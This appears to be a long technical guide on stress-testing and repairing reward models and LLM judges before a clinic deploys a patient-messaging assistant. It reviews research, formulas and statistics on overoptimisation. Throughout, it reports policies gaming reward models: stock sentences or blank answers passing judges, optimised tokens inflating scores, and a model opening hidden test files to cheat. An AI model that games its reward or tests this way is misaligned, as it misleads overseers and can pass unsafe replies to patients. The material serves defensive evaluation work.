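In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found the same rise and fall with open models. They still saw overoptimisation when they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Developers who use such a method still need a trial, even though they have no separate reward model to inspect.

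More training data postpones the decline, but each addition helps less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the most that optimisation can gain is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data adds at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful divergence, which for best-of-n means at most about ten times as many drafts.

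In the experiments, the peak gold score grew with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts, although plain ln M fitted the results for the smallest reward models about equally well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a policy in training. The law also describes only average quality, not rare harmful replies.

A tester would like to know whether quality will keep falling once it starts to fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem for best-of-n that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. Quality can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

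The theorem, as the paper words it, covers any bounded and non-negative measure of quality, and that is too broad. Suppose a reply is good (quality 1) if its score lies between the 55th and 65th percentiles, or between the 99.85th and 99.95th, and is worthless (quality 0) otherwise. The average quality of the winner is then

(0.65^n − 0.55^n) + (0.9995^n − 0.9985^n)

This gives a quality of 0.10 for one draft, 0.12 for two, 0.02 for 20, 0.38 for 1,000 and less than 0.01 for 10,000, so quality rises, falls, rises and falls again. The example is contrived, but the riddle shows that quality can also change direction more than once on real prompts. The clinics should therefore measure quality at the number of drafts they will use and at several larger numbers, and should not assume that it follows a simple curve between or beyond those points.

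A small KL divergence does not prove safety in practice either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still only 0.007. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Some training software reports KL divergence per token. If the 0.007 is per token, the divergence over a whole answer would be much larger, so testers should state whether their figure is per token or per answer.

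Policies at a similar KL divergence can also differ in how much they are overoptimised. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), maximum entropy reinforcement learning did not cause an immediate collapse in language models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but it severely overoptimised one with 2.8 billion at a similar KL divergence.

### Three levels of pressure

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, turned these ideas into a test procedure for process reward models that grade mathematics. A sound reward model has to meet four criteria:

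- Rewording a solution without changing its meaning leaves the score about the same.
- Corrupting the logic lowers the score substantially.
- Text optimised to raise the score does not lift flawed solutions to high scores.
- A policy trained on the score becomes more accurate.

The procedure has three tiers. The first tier checks the first two criteria with fixed edits, as in the tests on reworded pairs. The second tier checks the third criterion by searching for a sequence of tokens that raises the score of flawed solutions. The search uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the score, so the tester needs access to the reward model's weights. The third tier checks the last criterion by training a policy, which requires only the reward model's scores.

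In the first tier, rewording almost never moved a score by more than 0.1. Corrupting the logic had uneven effects. An invented assumption lowered the scores given by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by 0.78 on average, but those given by Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B by only 0.15. When the researchers attached a solution to an unrelated question, Skywork detected the mismatch and Qwen mostly didn't, according to the paper's text, but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. The safest reading is that neither model detected the mismatch reliably.

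Most of the later results fit in one table. The researchers optimised the tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, and then tested the tokens on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems.

| | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of flawed solutions before the search | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Score with 100 optimised tokens | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
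| Score of new flawed solutions, without and with the tokens | 0.31, 0.92 | 0.32, 0.38 | 0.29, 0.25 |
| Score reached by a trained policy | Above 0.8 | Not tested | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of that policy | 3–4% at its peak | Not tested | 0% |

The token search succeeded completely against the smallest model. Against Qwen, it ended with a lower score than it started with. Tokens that work against Qwen may still exist, since the result shows only that this search failed to find them.

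Within 100 training steps, a policy learned to exploit Qwen by writing one stock sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopping. Qwen is meant to find the first mistake in a solution, so it gives the solution the score of its lowest-scoring step. A sentence with no mathematics in it has no mistake to find. This scoring rule probably let the policy succeed, but Tiwari and colleagues think it also protected Qwen from the token search, because raising one step's score lowered others.

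The token search could only add text to a flawed solution, but the policy could leave the solution out. If a clinic's reward model scores replies by their worst sentence, the assistant could learn to thank patients for their message and say nothing else, and testing the reward model with inserted text would not reveal this.

When trained against the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out why these scored highly, the researchers reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so the wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can hardly reflect better reasoning, because accuracy was near zero.

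According to the paper's summary, these policies scored above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the paper reports only that the score in the Skywork run passed 0.8. The policy was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one correct answer. A policy that can't solve the problems can raise its score only by exploiting the scorer. The runs show that these reward models can be exploited, but a stronger policy given easier problems might have earned much of its reward by solving them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend a training run of this kind before anyone deploys a process reward model, and the Qwen result is the strongest support for that recommendation.

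### Judges that pass empty answers

LLM judges have failed in a similar way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and most were just an opening phrase such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had been given the correct answer.

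The researchers then gave ten trivial answers, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them as correct 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted fewer than 1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9%, so a larger judge was not always safer.

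Newer judges have largely stopped accepting these strings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one kind on 1.5% of the problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12. But a list of known strings is another fixed test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, a search through the judge's own likely outputs found tokens that raised the false-pass rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper bound, and more realistic additions raised the rate to at most 58%.

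Knowing what a judge accepts still leaves open which flaw a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues predicted this from a quantity they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded replies of a given kind in each training step:

exposure = replies per step × share of replies with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

Suppose each training step has 256 replies. One flaw appears in 0.1% of them and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure, the expected number of accepted replies with that flaw per step, is 0.23. A second flaw appears in 2% of replies and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure is 3.1. An audit of the judge alone would rank the first flaw as more serious, but the policy will probably learn the second one first.

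The policy exploited the reward model in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 did that flaw also have the highest acceptance rate. A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge with an accuracy of 97.9% was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model its developers had built it from, with an accuracy of 93.3%, was exploited in one of three. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) likewise reports that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up, and that systematic errors did more damage than random ones.

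These predictions come from an artificial situation, because Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to produce the flaws more often. Before that, it wrote one of the 14 flaws in 19 of 174,760 replies, and training it in that state led to no exploitation. The results show which known flaw a policy comes to exploit once it produces several, but don't indicate how often a policy would find one unaided. After the first exploit took hold, another that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it, and initial exposure did not predict these replacements.

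All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each reply with others to the same prompt, here in groups of eight. If the judge accepts a share q of a group, each accepted reply gets a boost proportional to

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The boost is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of replies and 0.70 when it accepts 64%. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly when honest attempts usually fail. This may partly explain why the AIME runs went wrong so quickly. For the clinics, this means a trial made up of routine questions about opening hours and repeat prescriptions could miss exploits that appear with difficult cases.

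### A medical rubric under pressure

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, is the closest published trial to the clinics' situation. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical questions, with an LLM judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different developers marked the answers against the same list. The researchers then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share that all three stronger judges rejected.

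With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65%. Before training, the same judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and wrongly credited only 10% of them. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to give full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require both a drug's dose and its main risk, and the answer might give only the dose.

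In the first run, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the run should have ended at step 200. The training judge's score was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so there was no sign in it that training should stop earlier.

Even after the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges who rated the answers as a whole preferred the original policy, while judges who used the criteria preferred the trained one. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise. The training judge and the panel had used the same list of criteria, so neither could penalise a fault that the list left out.

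### Designing the clinics' trial

The clinics' trial should optimise against the reward model at least as hard as real use will. If training will score two million replies, the trial should score at least two million, with the same algorithm, the same starting policy and a KL penalty no stronger than the planned one. A second run without the penalty would show how much the clinics depend on it. The testers should then draw 16 drafts per message from the trained policy and send the highest-scoring draft to the gate, with up to five attempts, because an exploit must survive all three stages to reach a patient.

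For best-of-n, one pool of drafts per message is enough to draw the whole curve. Sort N drafts from the lowest score to the highest. The chance that the kth draft wins when the system picks n of them at random is the number of ways to choose its n − 1 rivals from the k − 1 drafts below it, divided by the number of ways to choose n from N:

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Suppose a pool has only four drafts, and doctors rate their quality at 2, 5, 9 and 4, in order from the lowest reward model score to the highest.

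| Drafts compared | Chance that each draft wins, lowest score first | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 5.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4.00 |

Gao and colleagues used this method, as did Aouad and colleagues. It reduces the noise in the curve, but very large pools still take a lot of computing time. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. The clinics plan to use 16 drafts, so pools of 1,600 would test a hundred times that number and still be about an eighth the size of Coste and colleagues' pools.

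Training runs also need repeating with different random seeds, which change the order of the data and the replies the policy tries. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes one run in detail, in which a judge passed 216 wrong answers over 500 steps, but the average over ten runs was 655. If the policy learns an exploit in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that a single run won't reveal it and a 17% chance that five runs won't. The clinics should judge the reward model by its worst run, since they can't know whether the real training run will go as badly.

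Before trusting a trial that finds no exploits, testers should check that it can find one they planted. They could copy the reward model, add two points to every reply that contains some harmless word, and see whether the policy starts using that word. If it doesn't, the trial is too weak to justify trusting the real reward model. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar check with a judge they had rigged to accept any answer in the wrong format, and the policy was exploiting it by step 150, after about 300 rewarded replies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a testbed for planting biases in LLM judges.

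Planted flaws also let testers measure cheating without a grader. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) hid solutions and test files in 89 coding tasks and had a program record every time an agent opened them. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs with no warning, 15.9% with a general warning about unintended shortcuts, and none when it was told to avoid solution and test files. Every recorded case is certain, but the method misses exploits that nobody planted, so the rates are minimums.

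For everything else, the clinics' best available measure of true quality is the judgement of doctors who don't know the scores. The doctors can't read every reply, so a panel of strong LLM judges could do the frequent checks while the doctors read a random sample and all the replies with the very highest scores. The judges should come from different developers than the reward model. However, a panel can provide less independent information than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges had equally correlated errors, the correlation would be about 0.44, since 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.

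*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's every 20 steps and looking for where the two curves diverge. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or remove a divergence, because it shifts that judge's whole curve equally. A divergence is therefore good evidence of hacking. Parallel curves are weaker evidence of safety, because both judges may overrate the new kind of reply the policy has learned to write. The doctors should also rate some replies as a whole, without the checklist, to catch faults it omits.

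The stopping rule should be written down before the trial starts, because a rising score always makes it tempting to continue. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as established when the share of test replies containing it had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row, which prevents one noisy check from ending a run. The clinics could use the same form of rule for ordinary faults but stop at once if a doctor confirms a type of harmful reply on their list. They should apply the rule separately to emergencies and dosing.

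If the clinics use the trial to choose the training step with the highest ratings from the doctors, luck will account for part of that step's rating. New ratings on new messages give a fairer estimate of how good that version is. The safe limit for the real run should be somewhat below the earliest divergence in any of the trial runs.

A trial may also end with no divergence. The testers should then check whether the score rose and the replies changed. If the policy scores about the same as at the start, the trial did not test the reward model, and the clinics must repeat it with a stronger optimiser.

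## Repairing a reward model and testing the repair

Suppose the clinics' trial ends with an assistant that leaves out warnings about blood thinners because the reward model overrates replies without them. The developers can combine several scorers, retrain the reward model on replies it overrates, edit its weights, or restrict the optimisation. Published experiments give each approach some support, but none eliminated reward hacking, so the clinics have to test again after any repair.

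### Combining several scorers

An ensemble is a group of scorers whose scores a developer combines, usually by taking the average or the minimum. Suppose a harmful reply deserves a 2, and three of four scorers give it a 2 but the fourth gives it an 8. The average is 3.5, which would beat a safe reply that all four score at 3. The minimum is 2, so the safe reply would win. However, taking the minimum also means that a good reply can lose because one scorer underrates it. Neither rule helps if all four scorers give the harmful reply an 8.

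In 2023, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation. In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did not eliminate it, because a policy could still exploit errors that every member shared. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J scorers have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the error of their average has variance

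σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging four scorers with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single scorer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers cuts the variance only to 0.625 of the original, and no number of scorers can bring it below 0.5. In an audit of small open reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four scorers reduced the variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. This estimate may be too low, because they measured the errors against another scorer, and any mistake in that scorer's ratings looks like a mistake that all four share.

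Developers sometimes treat disagreement between an ensemble's members as a warning sign, but disagreement can't reveal an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab proved this with a simple substitution. If a reply's true quality were one point lower and every member's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a doctor's rating.

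Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the bias they share either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that the members' average bias would produce. Only the random error shrinks, in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members.

Using judges from different developers does not always stop a policy from exploiting the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run on school mathematics that averaged the judgments of four models from different developers. The score rose more smoothly than with one judge, but after some early improvement the policy's accuracy fell while the score kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, which may have made the score easier to exploit.

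The rule for combining scores seems to matter less than the scorers' errors. Afrin and Shihab used five scorers to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, choosing by the minimum score gave one for 10.8%, and using the best single scorer gave one for 7.5%. A perfect scorer would have found one for 36.7%. None of the six rules they tried was clearly better than the average. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these results provide little evidence about stronger models.

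### Retraining on overrated replies

In adversarial training, the developer searches for replies that the reward model overrates, pairs each with a better reply, and retrains the reward model to rank the better one higher.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the reward model to guide the search. Their method, REFORM, takes a policy trained to write bad replies and builds each reply token by token, choosing likely tokens that raise the score. It also runs the search in reverse, using a well-behaved policy to find good replies that score too low. The clinics would want both searches because underrated good replies would add to the nurses' workload.

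REFORM made the reward models 35% to 45% more robust on average to four kinds of altered text, such as padding and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to capitalised harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. These drops amount to about three and nine pairs out of 512, so they could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the policy's replies after PPO training as similar in quality to those obtained with the original reward model, or slightly better. This is a much weaker result than the one on altered text. The method also assumes that whatever the well-behaved policy writes is good, which a doctor would have to check in medical uses.

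Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against some attacks protects against others. They trained a reward model on crude spelling and word edits, token swaps guided by gradients, small disturbances to its internal representation of the text, and inserted sentences. Then they edited bad replies for up to 512 steps to try to make them outscore good ones. The training cut the success rate of the crude edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, and that of the gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%. But word swaps suggested by another language model, which the training had not included, still succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 99.3% before, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

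Repairing the reward model slightly improved the policy trained with it. An LLM judge preferred that policy in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy trained with the original reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The prompts were general, so these results provide little evidence about rare medical harms.

A repair that works on fixed rewordings may do very little against an optimiser. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores also made it more robust to other kinds of rewording. But when Tamber and colleagues tested paraphrase training against their search, the crude edits still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

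### A detector that adjusts the reward

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and train a detector to discount suspicious scores. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. A policy called the Hacker looks for high-scoring replies. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of each reply and estimates the probability A that the reply is genuinely good. The Hacker earns less when the Auditor detects an exploit, so it moves on to new ones, and the Auditor learns from those it missed. The developers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

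adjusted score = score × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the discount is. Among 1,000 high-scoring replies, the genuine ones had an average score of 0.91 and an average A of 0.89. The exploits scored 0.89 on average, almost the same, but their average A was 0.21. With γ = 2, a reply with the first pair of values would earn 0.72 and one with the second pair 0.04. The formula only makes sense if scores can't be negative, because multiplying −2 by a small number raises it.

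Beigi and colleagues compared this method, called ARA, with several other repairs after policy training. One was Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which looks for replies that reward models disagree on and uses them as negative examples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
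| PPO, no repair | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's replies | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced sycophancy but made the policy considerably less helpful. Adv-RM did somewhat better, but it searches for disagreement between its reward models, so it tends to miss errors they share. Retraining on the Hacker's replies helped more, though the policy still found many ways to exploit the reward model. Among the repairs, ARA had the best result in every column. Unrepaired PPO beat it only on helpfulness, by 0.6 points. But ARA's policy still cheated on code almost five times as often as the starting policy.

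The team that designed ARA also ran all the competing methods, on fairly small and old models, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Baum's objection to monitors also applies, since the policy can gain by evading the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues expect a frozen Auditor to keep working because it was trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it. The clinics should still use a different detector at the gate.

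### Editing the scoring vector

Retraining a reward model changes millions of weights, and the effects are hard to predict. HARVE, the repair method Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, changes only the last step in calculating the score. A scalar reward model turns a message and reply into a list of numbers, the vector h, and multiplies each number by the matching weight in a second vector, w. The score is the sum of these products, w·h.

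To repair a flaw, the developer takes the training pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, subtracts the good reply's h from the flawed reply's h, and averages the differences. Scaling that average to a length of 1 gives a direction v for the flaw. The new weights are

w_new = w − α·P·w

where P projects w onto the space spanned by the flaw directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. With a single flaw, P·w is simply (w·v)·v.

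Suppose h has only two numbers, one for how complete a reply is and one for how confident it sounds, and w = (1, 1). Removing a caveat makes a reply less complete and more confident, in the direction v = (−0.6, 0.8). Then w·v = −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so each unit of change in that direction raises the reward by 0.2. With α = 1, the new weights are (1, 1) − 0.2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, 0.84), and removing a caveat no longer changes the reward. That isn't enough, because removing a caveat should lower the reward. With α = 1.25, the weights are (1.15, 0.80), and each unit of change lowers the reward by 0.05. Liu and colleagues used values of α from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models.

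The same edit can damage other judgments. For a patient with chest pain, "Call an ambulance now" is a better reply than three careful paragraphs. Suppose the short reply scores 0.5 lower on completeness and 0.6 higher on confidence. Its overall score is then 0.1 higher than the long reply's under the original weights, but 0.095 lower under the edited ones.

HARVE raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the three or four flaws targeted in each model, according to the paper's text, although its table of results implies 24.0. Fine-tuning on the same examples helped much less. According to the text, all eight models also improved on flaws the edit did not target, but the table shows that three lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points. Some losses on RM-Bench were larger. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and another's on code fell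 from 44.2% to 37.1%, although both models' overall averages rose. Liu and colleagues had also used RM-Bench to choose α, so it was not an independent check. They did not train a policy against any edited model, so nobody knows whether the gains hold under optimisation.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, address extreme scores rather than particular flaws. They traced overoptimisation mainly to the length of h, which varies too much between replies. The score is w·h, so an unusually long h can produce an extreme score. Their remedy, sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a training penalty that keeps the scores in each batch summing to about zero. If a batch scored 1, −1, 2 and −2 became 1, −1, 9 and −2, the sum would rise from 0 to 7 and the penalty would push the scores back down. The penalty need not conflict with the human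 comparisons, which depend only on differences between scores.

A policy trained with such a reward model gave 40% shorter answers on a general chat test and had a 7% higher win rate. This result is encouraging and, unlike HARVE's results, was measured after policy training. The clinics would need to check what the shorter answers leave out, since they may omit warnings.

### Limiting the optimiser

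If the developers can't repair the reward model well enough, they can optimise less, either by strengthening the KL penalty or by stopping training before the point where quality fell in the trial. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the loss of true quality in ideal training, where the reward model's error appears in the exponential factor described earlier, e^(error/β). Doubling β therefore offsets an error as much as halving the error would. But it also halves the influence of every correct difference in score, which may be why the KL penalty in the table above lowered helpfulness by nine points.

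A more selective approach is to optimise for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu and colleagues assume only that true quality has a correlation r with the score on the starting policy's outputs. Many measures of quality fit that assumption, so at each step the method finds the one on which the current policy does worst and updates the policy to do better on it. This amounts to maximising the lower limit on improvement given earlier, r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²), where m is the rise in score and χ² measures how far the policy has moved.

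Suppose policy A raises the score by 1.5 with a χ² of 8, and policy B raises it by 1 with a χ² of 2. Ordinary training favors A. If r is 0.8, the guaranteed improvement is −0.24 for A and 0.20 for B, so worst-case training favors B. If r is 0.95, the guaranteed improvement is 0.68 for A and 0.64 for B, so worst-case training also favors A.

The choice of r therefore matters a lot, but in practice nobody knows its exact value. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 in their language-model experiment. The clinics could do better by having doctors rate a sample of the starting policy's replies and calculating r from the ratings.

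The method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that penalises only distance from the starting policy. The tests included simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management, as well as language-model training. In the language-model test, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy and did worse than the new method in the worst case. A larger reward model, not people, provided the "true" reward in that test. The guarantee also covers only average quality.

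### Holding back whole classes of flaw

A repaired reward model will usually do well on the examples used to repair it. New examples of the same flaw are a better test, but a policy can still exploit a different flaw. The clinics should therefore leave some classes of flaw out of the repair and test whether the model improves on those too.

Beigi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by training the Auditor on one class of exploit and then training policies on all three.

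| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained only on sycophancy shortened answers by 169 tokens, or 91% of the reduction achieved by the Auditor trained on length. It achieved only 31% of the possible reduction in cheating on code. If the researchers had held back only length for testing, they would have concluded that the repair worked on unfamiliar exploits in general.

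The held-back class should therefore be very different from the others. If the clinics repair the model with missing warnings about blood thinners and hold back missing questions about allergies, the test is too easy because both classes are omissions. It would be better to sort the doctors' list into groups such as omissions, invented facts, wrong doses and false reassurance. The developers then repair four copies of the reward model, leaving a different group out of each, and test each copy on the group it never saw. They can still use all four groups to repair the model they plan to use. The four results indicate how the repair procedure handles an unlisted flaw, but they are probably optimistic, because a flaw nobody thought of may be stranger than any on the list.

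### Repeating the trial

Next, the clinics repeat the trial optimisation, starting from the original policy. Rescoring the exploits from the first trial is worth doing, but it shows only that the reward model now rejects them. A new policy may find others, as one did after retraining on the Hacker's replies.

If there are several candidate repairs, a calculation that requires no training can narrow the choice first. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed how to predict the result of ideal training from the starting policy's replies alone. The tester averages the replies' quality ratings, weighting each by e^(score/β), where the score comes from the reward model. Suppose β is 1 and doctors rate three replies at 8, 6 and 2. The original reward model scores them 1, 1 and 2, so average quality is predicted to fall from 5.3 before training to 4.1 after it. With a repaired model that scores them 2,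 1 and 1, the prediction is 6.3. The estimate usually needed several hundred replies per message to settle, so LLM judges would have to supply most of the ratings. It also misses any exploit too rare to appear in the sample, so it can't replace the trial.

Accuracy on fixed pairs can't show whether a repair worked either. The most heavily trained reward model that Tamber and colleagues tested fitted ordinary held-out comparisons worse than the unrepaired one, yet the judge preferred the policies trained with it. The search for failures after the repair must also be at least as thorough as the one before it, because Tamber and colleagues found that a short search made reward models look far more robust than they were.

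### Finding what got worse

Finally, the clinics compare the old and new reward models pair by pair. Suppose the old one ranked 340 of 400 pairs correctly and the new one ranks 360. The repair may have corrected 20 rankings and introduced no errors, or corrected 32 and introduced 12. A doctor should read every pair that only the old model ranked correctly. If five of the 12 concern emergencies, the clinics should reject the repair despite its higher overall accuracy.

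The release cut-off also needs resetting, because most repairs shift the scores. In the two-number example, the edit raises the score of a reply with h = (2, 1) from 3.0 to 3.1 and lowers the score of one with h = (1, 2) from 3.0 to 2.75. If the cut-off stayed at 3.0, the gate would now hold the second reply, whether or not it was safe.

If the repair fails on a held-back class, the developers will look at the failures and try again. That class has then influenced the repair and can no longer stand in for an unknown flaw. After a few rounds, the doctors will have to write a new class of harmful replies before the next retest.

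## How many tests a low failure rate takes

Suppose the repaired reward model passes every retest, and doctors then read 5,000 of the assistant's replies without finding a harmful one. The clinics' limit is one harmful reply in 10,000 messages. An assistant that gave harmful replies at twice that rate would still have a 37% chance of producing 5,000 harmless replies in a row, so the doctors' result is weak evidence that the assistant meets the limit.

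### What a clean record shows

If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. If 5,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,700. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. An assistant that exceeded that limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 30,000. The probability that an assistant that passes meets the limit also depends on how likely it was to meet it before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

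If one test fails, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of at most one failure is 5%. This bound is about 4.74/n, and each further failure raises it.

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to support one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 77,500 |

One failure in 30,000 tests therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most one in 6,300. The clinics can't read another 17,400 replies to reach the next row of the table, because an assistant exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would be 7.6% instead of 5%. If the developers fix the cause of the failure, the count starts again from zero because the fixed assistant is a new one.

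Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good assistants. An assistant that does harm in one message in 30,000, a third of the limit, has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 30,000 tests. If the clinics plan from the start to run 77,500 tests and allow up to three failures, the same assistant has a 74% chance of passing.

### The cost in doctors' time

*Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet* (Kummervold and Johnsen, 2011) found that doctors took an average of 2.3 minutes to answer a patient's question. Reviewing a finished reply may take about as long, since the reviewer has to read the question and check the answer. At two minutes each, 30,000 replies would take 1,000 hours to review, or 2,000 if two doctors read every reply.

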